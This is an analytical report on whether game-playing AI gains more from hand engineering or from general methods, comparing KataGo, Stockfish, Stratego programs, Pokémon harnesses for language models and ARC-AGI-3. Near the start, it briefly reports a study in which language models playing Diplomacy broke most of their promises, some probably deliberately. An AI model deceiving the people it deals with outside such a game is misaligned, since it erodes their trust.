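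Cicero wrote its messages from the orders it planned to play, which kept it largely honest. Without these intents, the models' messages often didn't match their orders. Duffy and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4o to find promises and check whether the player kept them. The four models they studied broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit. Some of these were probably deliberate betrayals, which are part of the game, but the check also counted failures to act, so it couldn't distinguish forgotten promises from lies.

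Other tests are less like Cicero's. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) measures the basic skill of models such as GPT-4o and o1 against passive opponents without negotiation, and also runs games with two to five agents. *DipLLM* fine-tunes a language model for no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages, as an alternative to systems that use a lot of compute to generate games.

None of these tests measured a general language model against human players, which was the hard part of Cicero's task. Duffy and colleagues list human opponents as future work. The closest study is *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), which compares how models and people negotiate. The researchers gave language models situations from human games on webDiplomacy and sorted the resulting messages by eight tactics, such as proposing moves, building rapport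 and apologising. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning on human messages brought them closer. Human messages can therefore still change how a newer model negotiates, but it is less clear whether they would also help it win. In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres, but the correlations were weak (at most 0.24), and players who are already doing well may have more to discuss.

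## Does hand engineering make players stronger or only cheaper to train?

Marcus and Davis read Cicero as evidence for hand-built structure. Three years earlier, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to do better. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over slightly more time than a typical project takes.

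Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it stops helping and can even hold back progress. Breakthroughs come from scaling up search and learning. He cites Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He says the two approaches need not conflict but in practice do, because they compete for researchers' time and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

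The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later with six objections in *A Better Lesson*. In four of them he argues that human work has only moved: people design convolutional layers so that a network needn't learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, assemble and label huge training sets, choose an architecture for each problem, and build special chips for the resulting networks. His other two objections are that training was becoming too expensive for universities and that chips were improving more slowly while using more power. He concludes that researchers should count "the total cost of any solution", including the human ingenuity.

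Sutton and Brooks could both be right, since Sutton is mostly asking which methods end up strongest and Brooks is mostly asking what it takes to get there. The two questions are hard to separate in an experiment, because a technique that speeds up training also produces a stronger player at any given point in training. Faster training is the technique's only benefit if the plainer method would eventually catch up.

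### KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play alone. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) reports training it on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years, and AlphaZero's own Go run took about 41 TPU-years. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both used the same amount of search. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than ELF and at least ten times less than Leela Zero, another reproduction that volunteers trained over several years. The Leela Zero estimate is rough because some of that project's data is lost and bugs slowed its early training.

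Some of KataGo's improvements would work in other games, including one that varies the length of the search. AlphaZero's value output learns from only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output learns by copying searches, which need to be long because a short one seldom improves on the network's first guess. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and trains only on the moves it searched deeply. With the initial limits of 600 and 100 simulations, it averages 225 per move, so it can play more than two and a half games using the compute of one game with 600 throughout.

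Another improvement gives unlikely moves a fairer trial. If the search tries a move at all, KataGo makes sure that the move receives at least

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\textstyle\sum N}$$

simulations, where $P$ is its prior probability and $\sum N$ the number of simulations so far. A move with a prior of 0.05 in a search of 600 gets about eight. Most such moves turn out to be bad, so before training KataGo subtracts the visits that the search would not have chosen by itself, and the network doesn't learn to imitate its own experiments. KataGo also has layers that summarise the whole board, which lets the network judge a local pattern in the light of distant stones, and an extra output that predicts the opponent's reply.

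The rest is specific to Go. The network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end and the winning margin. Its inputs include liberties, ladders and areas that are certain to stay alive, and two small rules shorten the end of the game. Wu removed one technique at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. The last column shows how many times longer the reduced version took than the full one to reach the same rating.

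| Removed | Type | Rating | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Varying search length | General | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced visits and their subtraction | General | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Whole-board layers | General | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | General | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go inputs and end-of-game rules | Go | 1,168 | 1.55 |

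Multiplying the slowdowns gives about 3.6 for the general techniques, 2.6 for the Go-specific ones and 9.1 for everything, far less than 50. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He also thinks differences in infrastructure and implementation explain some of the remaining gap. He didn't have the thousands of chips needed to check.

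Even the Go-specific part contains a general idea. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where it went wrong, but the ownership prediction will have a large error in that corner. Wu suggests that predicting the parts of a result should help wherever the result depends on them, but somebody still has to work out what those parts are in each new game.

After two days of training, the version of KataGo without Go inputs was 161 Elo points weaker, but 1.55 times as much training would have closed a gap of that size. The inputs therefore seem to have reduced the training KataGo needed, rather than raised the strength it could eventually reach. This fits AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than AlphaGo Master without Master's Go knowledge. Nobody has trained KataGo with and without its Go knowledge until both versions stopped improving, so the knowledge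 could still give a small permanent advantage.

KataGo also gives little support to the idea that built-in knowledge holds back progress, since its Go features did not stop it from benefiting from more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper about ways to exploit the program, reports that later KataGo networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the 2019 version, and describes them as even stronger.

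### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

In chess, the specialised program, Stockfish, has regained the lead. When AlphaZero beat it in 2017, Stockfish still judged positions with formulas that people had written. In 2020 its developers added an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type of small neural network that came from computer shogi.

A large network like AlphaZero's would slow Stockfish down too much, because Stockfish examines millions of positions per second on ordinary processors. NNUE saves time by reusing its work from one position to the next. Its first layer adds up a list of weights for every piece on its current square. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program only has to update the old sum $h$:

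$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{knight, g1}} + w_{\text{knight, f3}}$$

The weights also depend on where the king stands, so the sum must be recomputed from scratch when the king moves. The remaining layers are small. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search around this network, which skips lines that cannot affect its choice, and many hand-tuned rules about which moves to examine less deeply.

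Stockfish's long-standing rival is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and runs a much larger network on GPUs. The two have often met in the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. In Season 28, in September 2025, Stockfish won 57.5 to 42.5, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. It won 36 games and lost 21. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that one of those wins came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 in each of the six finals from Season 23 to Season 28, according to a participant in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

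Leela lost its place in the next final to Reckless, another program that combines a small network with alpha-beta search, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in April 2026, which Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports was its twelfth title in a row. Leela may not have fallen far behind, since the same forum thread says it scored 50% against Stockfish in the preliminary league, though over only a few games.

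Stockfish's engineering seems to have made it stronger, because years of further training have not brought Leela level with it. The margin is modest, however, and depends on the hardware, since there is no exact way to match processor cores with GPUs. Stockfish's neural network, NNUE, does not explain the whole winning streak. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* dates the streak from Season 18, and *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* reports that Stockfish adopted NNUE for Season 19.

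Sutton's lesson fits only part of this history. Learned evaluation replaced decades of handwritten chess knowledge, as he would have expected, but the specialised search around it has remained competitive with a more general one. The specialised program, Stockfish, also benefits from the general one, because its developers train its networks on data from the Leela project.

### Two programs for Stratego

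In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. With so much hidden information, the search methods that worked in poker require too much computation.

DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, avoided the problem by learning from self-play without search. A player in a game like this has to be unpredictable, and ordinary self-play can go round in cycles, as in StarCraft. DeepNash dampens them by changing the reward $r$ to

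$$r' = r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi'(b)}{\pi'_{\text{reg}}(b)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the player's own action, $\pi'(b)$ that of the opponent's, and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. Each side pays for departing from a reference policy, marked "reg". Once play settles down, the settled policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In theory this leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

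Ataraxos, built by university researchers, is much stronger than DeepNash and cost far less to train. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in detail.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 34 | 6 |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
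| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Input planes | 82 | 487 |
| Search during play | A two-step check for blunders | 1,000 simulated continuations of 40 moves |
| Main result | Won 42 of 50 ranked online games | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |

The estimate of DeepNash's cost relies partly on one researcher's memory that the run lasted two to three months. Both figures cover only the final training and exclude salaries and failed experiments.

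The evidence is also weaker for DeepNash than for Ataraxos. DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon website, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer. When Niemeijer, who has four world titles, played Ataraxos, he knew it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The two programs have never met, because DeepMind says that DeepNash's code no longer works.

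Much of the saving came from better training methods. Ataraxos starts with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then reduces both together. In iteration $n$, the weight of that pull on its moves is $0.05/n^{0.3}$, which falls to about 0.006 by the thousandth iteration. If the weight falls too quickly, the player improves fast at first, then becomes predictable and stops learning. Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and, surprisingly, made the final player stronger.

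It can search, too. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program simulates continuations from many such guesses to estimate a value $\hat q$ for each legal move. It then picks its move at random with probabilities

$$\pi_{\text{search}} \propto \left[e^{\hat q}\,\rho^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the move network's own preference, $\rho$ is random play, $\alpha$ is 0.002 and $\beta$ is 0.02. Suppose that the network prefers move A to move B by 60% to 40%, $\rho$ treats them equally, and the search values them at 0.10 and 0.12. B's probability then rises to about 63%. Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. With $\beta$ set to zero the rating dropped to 1,733, because the search then relied too heavily on opponents playing like Ataraxos itself.

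Both programs needed people who understood Stratego. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, spent months looking for weaknesses in DeepNash, and the team added handwritten rules in response. Under one rule, DeepNash assumes that a piece isn't a spy if it passes up a chance to attack a known marshal. Others remove very unlikely moves and stop DeepNash from endlessly threatening the same piece. Perolat and colleagues found that two of the rules, a memory rule and a blunder check, made little difference when DeepNash played itself but seemed to prevent mistakes against people.

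Ataraxos has no such rules for choosing moves. The team instead put knowledge of Stratego into its inputs, which record which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others and how each captured piece was lost. The team also wrote a GPU simulator, with special code for the rules against endless chasing, and aimed for about ten million board updates per second. The main ablations test the training methods, so it is unclear how much the detailed inputs contribute.

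The group built versions of Ataraxos for Barrage (Stratego with eight pieces a side), the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. They kept the overall design but changed the networks and many settings. The Barrage version beat the top human players, and the other two beat the previous best programs. An earlier program for a game with hidden information was also cheap to train. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used under $150 of cloud computing to train Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

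### A simple cost model

A little arithmetic shows when a general method is worth building. The model here is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let the total effort for $n$ games be

$$C(n) = F + mn, \qquad m = h + pc$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of developing the method and $m$ the cost of each game. The cost of a game consists of human work $h$ and $c$ units of computation at a price $p$. If the general method ($g$) has the higher fixed cost but costs less per game than specialised builds ($s$), it becomes cheaper once

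$$n > \frac{F_g - F_s}{m_s - m_g}$$

In a hypothetical comparison, with computation also converted to person-months, specialised builds take a fixed 10 person-months, plus 30 of human work and 10 of computation per game. The general method takes a fixed 100 person-months, plus only 5 of human work but 25 of computation per game.

| Price of computation | Specialised, per game | General, per game | General method cheaper from |
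|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 55 | Never |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 games |
| 0.5 | 35 | 17.5 | 6 games |
| 0.1 | 31 | 7.5 | 4 games |

Cheaper computation favours the general method, but even if computation were free, the method would not be worthwhile for three games, because somebody would still have to develop it. For a team that wants to win at one game, specialised work is the sensible choice at every price in the table.

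The same reasoning applies to a single piece of game knowledge. If it makes training $s$ times faster, it pays for itself as long as the human work costs less than

$$pc\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)$$

where $c$ is the computation that the plain method would need. KataGo's Go-specific techniques, with $s$ at about 2.6, are worth up to 62% of that bill. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, they saved about $39,000 on the 2019 run. If the same factor held for the later networks, the saving would be more than $1.1 million. Cheaper chips make such knowledge less valuable, but people also use cheaper chips to train for longer, and that makes it more valuable again.

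The model applies only if both approaches reach the required strength, which isn't always true. It also treats the resources needed for a game as known in advance, but OpenAI's Rerun experiment suggested that most of the computation for Dota 2 had gone into finding the design.

### What the engineering bought

In Go, hand engineering saved computing power and time. Wu could have waited for faster hardware instead, and the length of the wait depends on whose forecast one accepts. The Go-specific techniques gave a speed-up of 2.6, equal to about 1.4 doublings of computing power. Brooks cites warnings that the doubling time for a single chip was going from one year to twenty, which would make the wait 28 years. AI chips improved faster than that. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 is about eight times as fast as its V100 of 2017 at the arithmetic that neural networks use, or one doubling every 20 months.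 At that rate, the Go-specific techniques were worth a little over two years of chip progress, and KataGo's whole fiftyfold saving was worth more than nine. Nine years is much longer than a typical research project, and most of the improvements Wu measured were general rather than specific to Go.

Stockfish is the best evidence that hand engineering can make a player stronger, though a learned network now does the part of the job that chess experts used to do by hand. In Stratego, better methods made Ataraxos both stronger and cheaper to train than DeepNash, which had several hundred times the training budget and still lost to the best humans. Sutton can claim those methods as general ones built on learning and search. But people had to invent them and write a simulator fast enough for a university to afford the training, and Brooks wanted to count that kind of work.

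## Do general-purpose language models still need engineering for each game?

A general-purpose language model can play a game nobody trained it to play, because its training text covers most games and it can follow written instructions. Most of the remaining engineering is in the harness that connects the model to the game. The Diplomacy harness of Duffy and colleagues contained a fair amount of knowledge about Diplomacy. The Pokémon video games are a better example of how this work has shrunk, because several developers have built Pokémon harnesses for successively stronger models since 2025.

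In a Pokémon game, the player explores a world of towns, caves and mazes, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player must beat eight gym leaders, earning a badge from each, to reach the final battles. The game takes a person about 25 hours.

One of the simplest harnesses is about 800 lines of Python. The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, used it in July 2026 to connect Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to Pokémon FireRed. It repeats the following steps:

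1. The harness sends the model a screenshot and the model's own notes.
2. The model describes what it sees, decides what to do and returns a short list of buttons, such as "up" five times to walk along a corridor.
3. The harness presses the buttons, waits until the picture stops changing and takes a new screenshot.
4. After every 20 turns, the harness asks the model for a summary and replaces the older messages with it.

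Playing doesn't change the model's weights, so anything it learns during the game is lost unless the harness saves it as text. Early in this run, the model walked into a ledge, worked out that it could only cross ledges downward, and wrote this in its notes. After that, it had no more trouble with ledges.

### What the early Pokémon harnesses supplied

Earlier models needed much more help. In 2025 Anthropic began streaming games of Pokémon Red played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported that David Hershey, who built the harness, had Claude write much of the code. Futurism reported that the harness read data such as the player's coordinates from the game's memory and included a pathfinding tool. Soon afterwards Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, built a different harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon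 Blue. He described it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The table compares both harnesses with qingze's.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5, qingze's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with an overlay | Screenshot with a grid | Plain screenshot |
| Data from the game's memory | Coordinates and other facts | Position, team and map details | None |
| Navigation | Pathfinding tool | Text map of explored areas, route-planning helper | None |
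| Other helpers | A critic that checks the notes | A boulder-puzzle helper and a critic | None |
| Memory | A collection of notes | A summary about every 100 actions | Notes, and a summary every 20 turns |

Much of Zhang's work compensated for Gemini's weak vision. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, says that Gemini struggled to use the pixels of the Game Boy screen, so the harness had to translate the screen into text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well.

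Gemini's two problem-solving helpers were copies of Gemini with special instructions. One planned maze routes, some more than 100 steps long, by working through a search procedure in text. Zhang added the other for the boulder puzzles near the end of the game. A third copy criticised Gemini's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, using only what the model had learned about Pokémon in training.

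Zhang changed the harness a lot during Gemini's first run, adjusting it whenever Gemini got stuck. That run took 813 hours and ended in May 2025, when Gemini became the first language model to complete the game. He says he gave only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. In a second run, with a harness that stayed the same throughout, Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. That suggests the engineering saved a lot of time, but Google had also released a newer version of the model between the runs, and one run of each kind isn't enough to separate the two causes.

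Zhang asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark, since Claude and Gemini received different tools and information. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, also stresses that the results depended strongly on the harness. Comparing models on the same harness is more informative. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one such comparison in *Continual Harness*, where Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones of Pokémon Crystal in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the difference came from a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but eventually stepped into one and found the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to mistaken assumptions and needed 16,403 turns to get the next badge.

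### Letting the model build its own helpers

For the next game, Pokémon Yellow Legacy, Zhang removed the helpers he had written and gave Gemini general tools for running code, editing notes and creating its own helpers. Gemini finished the game on hard mode in August 2025. It kept rewriting its battle instructions and reached the final opponent four times before winning.

Gemini's own tools could also get it stuck. It once wrote a program to choose a destination from a menu, deleted the old tool and wrote in its notes that it should trust the new one. It then called the program in a format that the harness didn't accept, and stayed in the same place for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

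Karten and colleagues then automated the repairs that Zhang had made between runs. At regular intervals, their system has the model read its recent play, look for signs of failure such as walking in circles, and revise its instructions, helpers, reusable programs and stored notes without restarting the game. They compared this self-revising harness with a minimal harness and with an expert one, which included a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Measured by button presses, the self-revising harness closed more than half the gap between the other two in Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald.

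The programs the model wrote improved as it played. At first, its best navigation programs found routes nearly 50% worse than the best possible ones. The gap soon fell below 10% and stayed there.

How much the method helped depended on the model. The table shows the share of 31 Emerald milestones reached and the cost of running the model. The self-revising harness started from scratch with Pro, while its Flash figures are for a version that started from an earlier run's harness and kept revising it.

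| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Self-revising harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost |

For Pro, the better harness mainly made play cheaper, since the minimal one already got it through nearly all the milestones. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, did worse when it could revise its own harness. The benefit also depended on the model in the card game Slay the Spire, where Anthropic reports that saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's.

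The "minimal" harness still included some engineering specific to Pokémon. Each turn, it used the game's memory to draw a text map of walls, people and walkable squares, because current models have trouble judging positions in a picture. The 31 milestones end at the third of the game's eight gyms, so the experiment did not test the later puzzles and battles.

### Playing from screenshots

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished FireRed with a minimal harness that gave it only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with such help. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the cost or the number of attempts, so qingze tried to repeat the result.

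Fable 5 won its first badge in that attempt after 1,785 turns and $65.40. By the end of the test, after 2,000 turns and $73.50, it had moved on to the next route. The test independently confirms only the start of Anthropic's claim. qingze estimates that finishing the game would take tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars. The estimate is probably too low, because 2,000 turns covered about 19 minutes on the game's own clock. At that rate, 25 hours of game time would take about 158,000 turns and $5,800.

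Even so, the result is a large advance on what models could do a year earlier. Benchmark developers disagree about how much help to give models. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a test of how quickly models can finish video games, contrasts LMGame-Bench, which provides aids for perception and memory, with VideoGameBench, which tests whether models can finish popular games at all. According to qingze, the best models playing from screenshots had completed on average only 0.48% of the games on VideoGameBench.

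Models have also become better at keeping notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. The older one, Sonnet 3.5, had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders and had earned three badges. One of its files listed lessons from its own failures, such as how to beat an opponent that puts its target to sleep. A developer no longer had to decide how to organise the notes.

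However, qingze found that Fable 5 already knew the game well. The model's instructions were to trust only the screen and its notes, because the layout might differ from what it remembered. It still wrote down which item it would have to collect, and from which town, 141 turns before it received the item. It also recognised an opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he had.

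Fable 5's run is therefore good evidence that Pokémon now needs little engineering, but weaker evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar game. People had already worked out the route and published it in guides, which the model presumably learned from. AlphaStar's developers had to collect human games of StarCraft II and train on them. A language model gets much of this kind of human knowledge from its general training on text, without extra work by the person who wants it to play Pokémon.

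### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on games they cannot have read guides to. The games are abstract, turn-based puzzles without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and people could solve all of them.

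*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results for the September 2026 model with two harnesses. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
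| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard harness is the same for models from every company. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to choose what to write in its notes for later. Astra developed a compact notation for its notes. In one puzzle with moving parts, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a part by its colour.

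The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations. Suppose Astra has tried a lever, found that it moves a bridge, and ruled out two explanations of how the bridge works. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning available, whereas with the Standard harness Astra has to write it all down or risk repeating the work.

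Neither feature contains anything about the games, and both could be just as useful for a long programming task. Adding them still took engineering, but the work was on general context management rather than on any particular game. The company that makes the model does this work once, as part of building a general method, and can use it for every game. ARC Prize changed both features together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

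Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on the tasks that both harnesses solved.

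ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. One could argue that the Provider Adapter is the more natural test, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. The appropriate score depends on the purpose, but a comparison should use the same harness for both models. Many reports, including one by TNW, compare Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a big improvement.

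In another setup, called PRO-LONG, there was still engineering for each game, but Astra did it by writing and running its own code. It wrote separate tools for each game. For one with moving guards, it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar score with a general toolkit for building AI agents. This would be further evidence that the harness does not have to be specific to games, but the figure comes from the company that makes the toolkit.

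As with the Atari benchmark, people gave all the games a common interface in advance, so the test doesn't measure the work of connecting a model to a new game. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

### Chess, Werewolf and poker

Chess needs even less preparation than Pokémon, because a few lines of text can describe the whole position. In 2025 Google and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. In the first chess ranking, according to Chessdom, the models received only text, had no tools and got no help checking whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won a separate exhibition tournament.

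The organisers said in a launch announcement, quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, that models were playing games "not very well atm". By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking, and Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that they were a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models.

A high place in such a ranking shows only that a model plays better than other language models. Kelly contrasts Stockfish's fast search with language models, which use pattern recognition to consider far fewer moves, but gives no results of games between them. A program that considers fewer moves can still play well, as AlphaZero did against Stockfish, but AlphaZero had learned from self-play which moves were worth considering.

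In February 2026, Game Arena added two games with hidden information, Werewolf and two-player poker. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify secret werewolves through discussion and votes. The players communicate entirely in ordinary language, which suits language models particularly well, and the two Gemini 3 models led that ranking too. The poker matches were also between language models, so a win would not show that a model could match a specialised poker program such as Pluribus.

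### Less engineering does not mean superhuman play

A system that needs little engineering for each game may still be good at only a few games, and even one that is good at many may not be superhuman at any. Fable 5's FireRed run is evidence that less engineering is needed. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence of general competence, because one model learned a set of unfamiliar games without training on each. AlphaZero was superhuman and needed little engineering for each game, but each trained player could play only one game.

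With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The baseline is the median of the people who completed each level, and ARC Prize did not select its testers for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show superhuman play in the sense used for chess or Go. Nobody has measured how Astra compares with the best human players after they have practised on games of this kind.

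In Pokémon, language models are still far slower than expert players. Karten and colleagues note that a leading human speedrunner gets through Emerald's 31 milestones in about 61 minutes, whereas their runs lasted 24 hours. Some of that time was spent waiting for the model's replies, but the models also took wrong turns and repeated failed actions.

Using a language model also shifts the cost of playing. A specialised player is expensive to build and train but usually cheap to run afterwards, while a language model costs money on every turn. If $B$ is the cost of preparing a player for one game and $q$ the cost of each playthrough, the specialised player ($s$) becomes cheaper than the language model ($l$) after

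$$k > \frac{B_s - B_l}{q_l - q_s}$$

playthroughs, provided that both play well enough. Suppose that a specialised player costs $50,000 to prepare and $1 per playthrough, and a language model costs $5,000 to connect and $1,000 per playthrough. These figures are invented, though $1,000 is less than qingze's run suggests for FireRed. The specialised player is then cheaper from the 46th playthrough. Someone who wants to play a hundred games once each should use the language model, and someone who wants to play one game thousands of times should still build the specialised player.

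## Can AI systems now do the engineering themselves?

AI systems may learn to design inputs, write simulators and tune rewards themselves. The researcher Eric Drexler expects this in his AI-services picture, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this picture, general AI capability comes from a growing set of task-focused systems and the process that develops them, not from one agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI research is a collection of tasks that specialised tools can take over. The tasks he lists include choosing what to build, designing, training, testing and deploying it, learning from its use and upgrading it. AI could then speed up its own development without any agent that rewrites itself.

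Recent experiments with games have automated two kinds of work. In some, a machine designs a learning method that many games can share. In others, it does the work that a team would otherwise repeat for each game. In the cost model $C(n) = F + mn$, automating the first kind lowers the fixed cost $F$, and automating the second lowers the cost per game, $m$.

### A learned learning rule

People wrote the formulas by which AlphaZero, MuZero and PPO improve their networks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced the formula with a second neural network, the "meta-network". It takes in a player's predictions and rewards and defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first updates are useless. In simplified form, the system improves it with two alternating steps:

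$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

$\theta$ stands for the player's weights, $\eta$ for the meta-network's weights, $L_\eta$ for the loss the meta-network defines, and $J$ for how well the updated player scores. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes. The first step trains the player, and the second changes the meta-network so that its next update produces a better player.

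Suppose a player has a single weight, and the rule moves it a tenth of the way towards a target $\eta$. Raising $\eta$ by 1 then raises the new weight by 0.1. If each unit of weight adds 5 points in the game, each unit of $\eta$ adds 0.5 points, so the second step raises $\eta$. The real system does this for whole networks, using hundreds of players that each practise in their own environment.

The players also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified. AlphaZero's designers decided that its value output should predict the winner, but in the DeepMind experiment the meta-network learned how to use the extra predictions. Some of them came to predict large rewards or how random the player's later choices would be.

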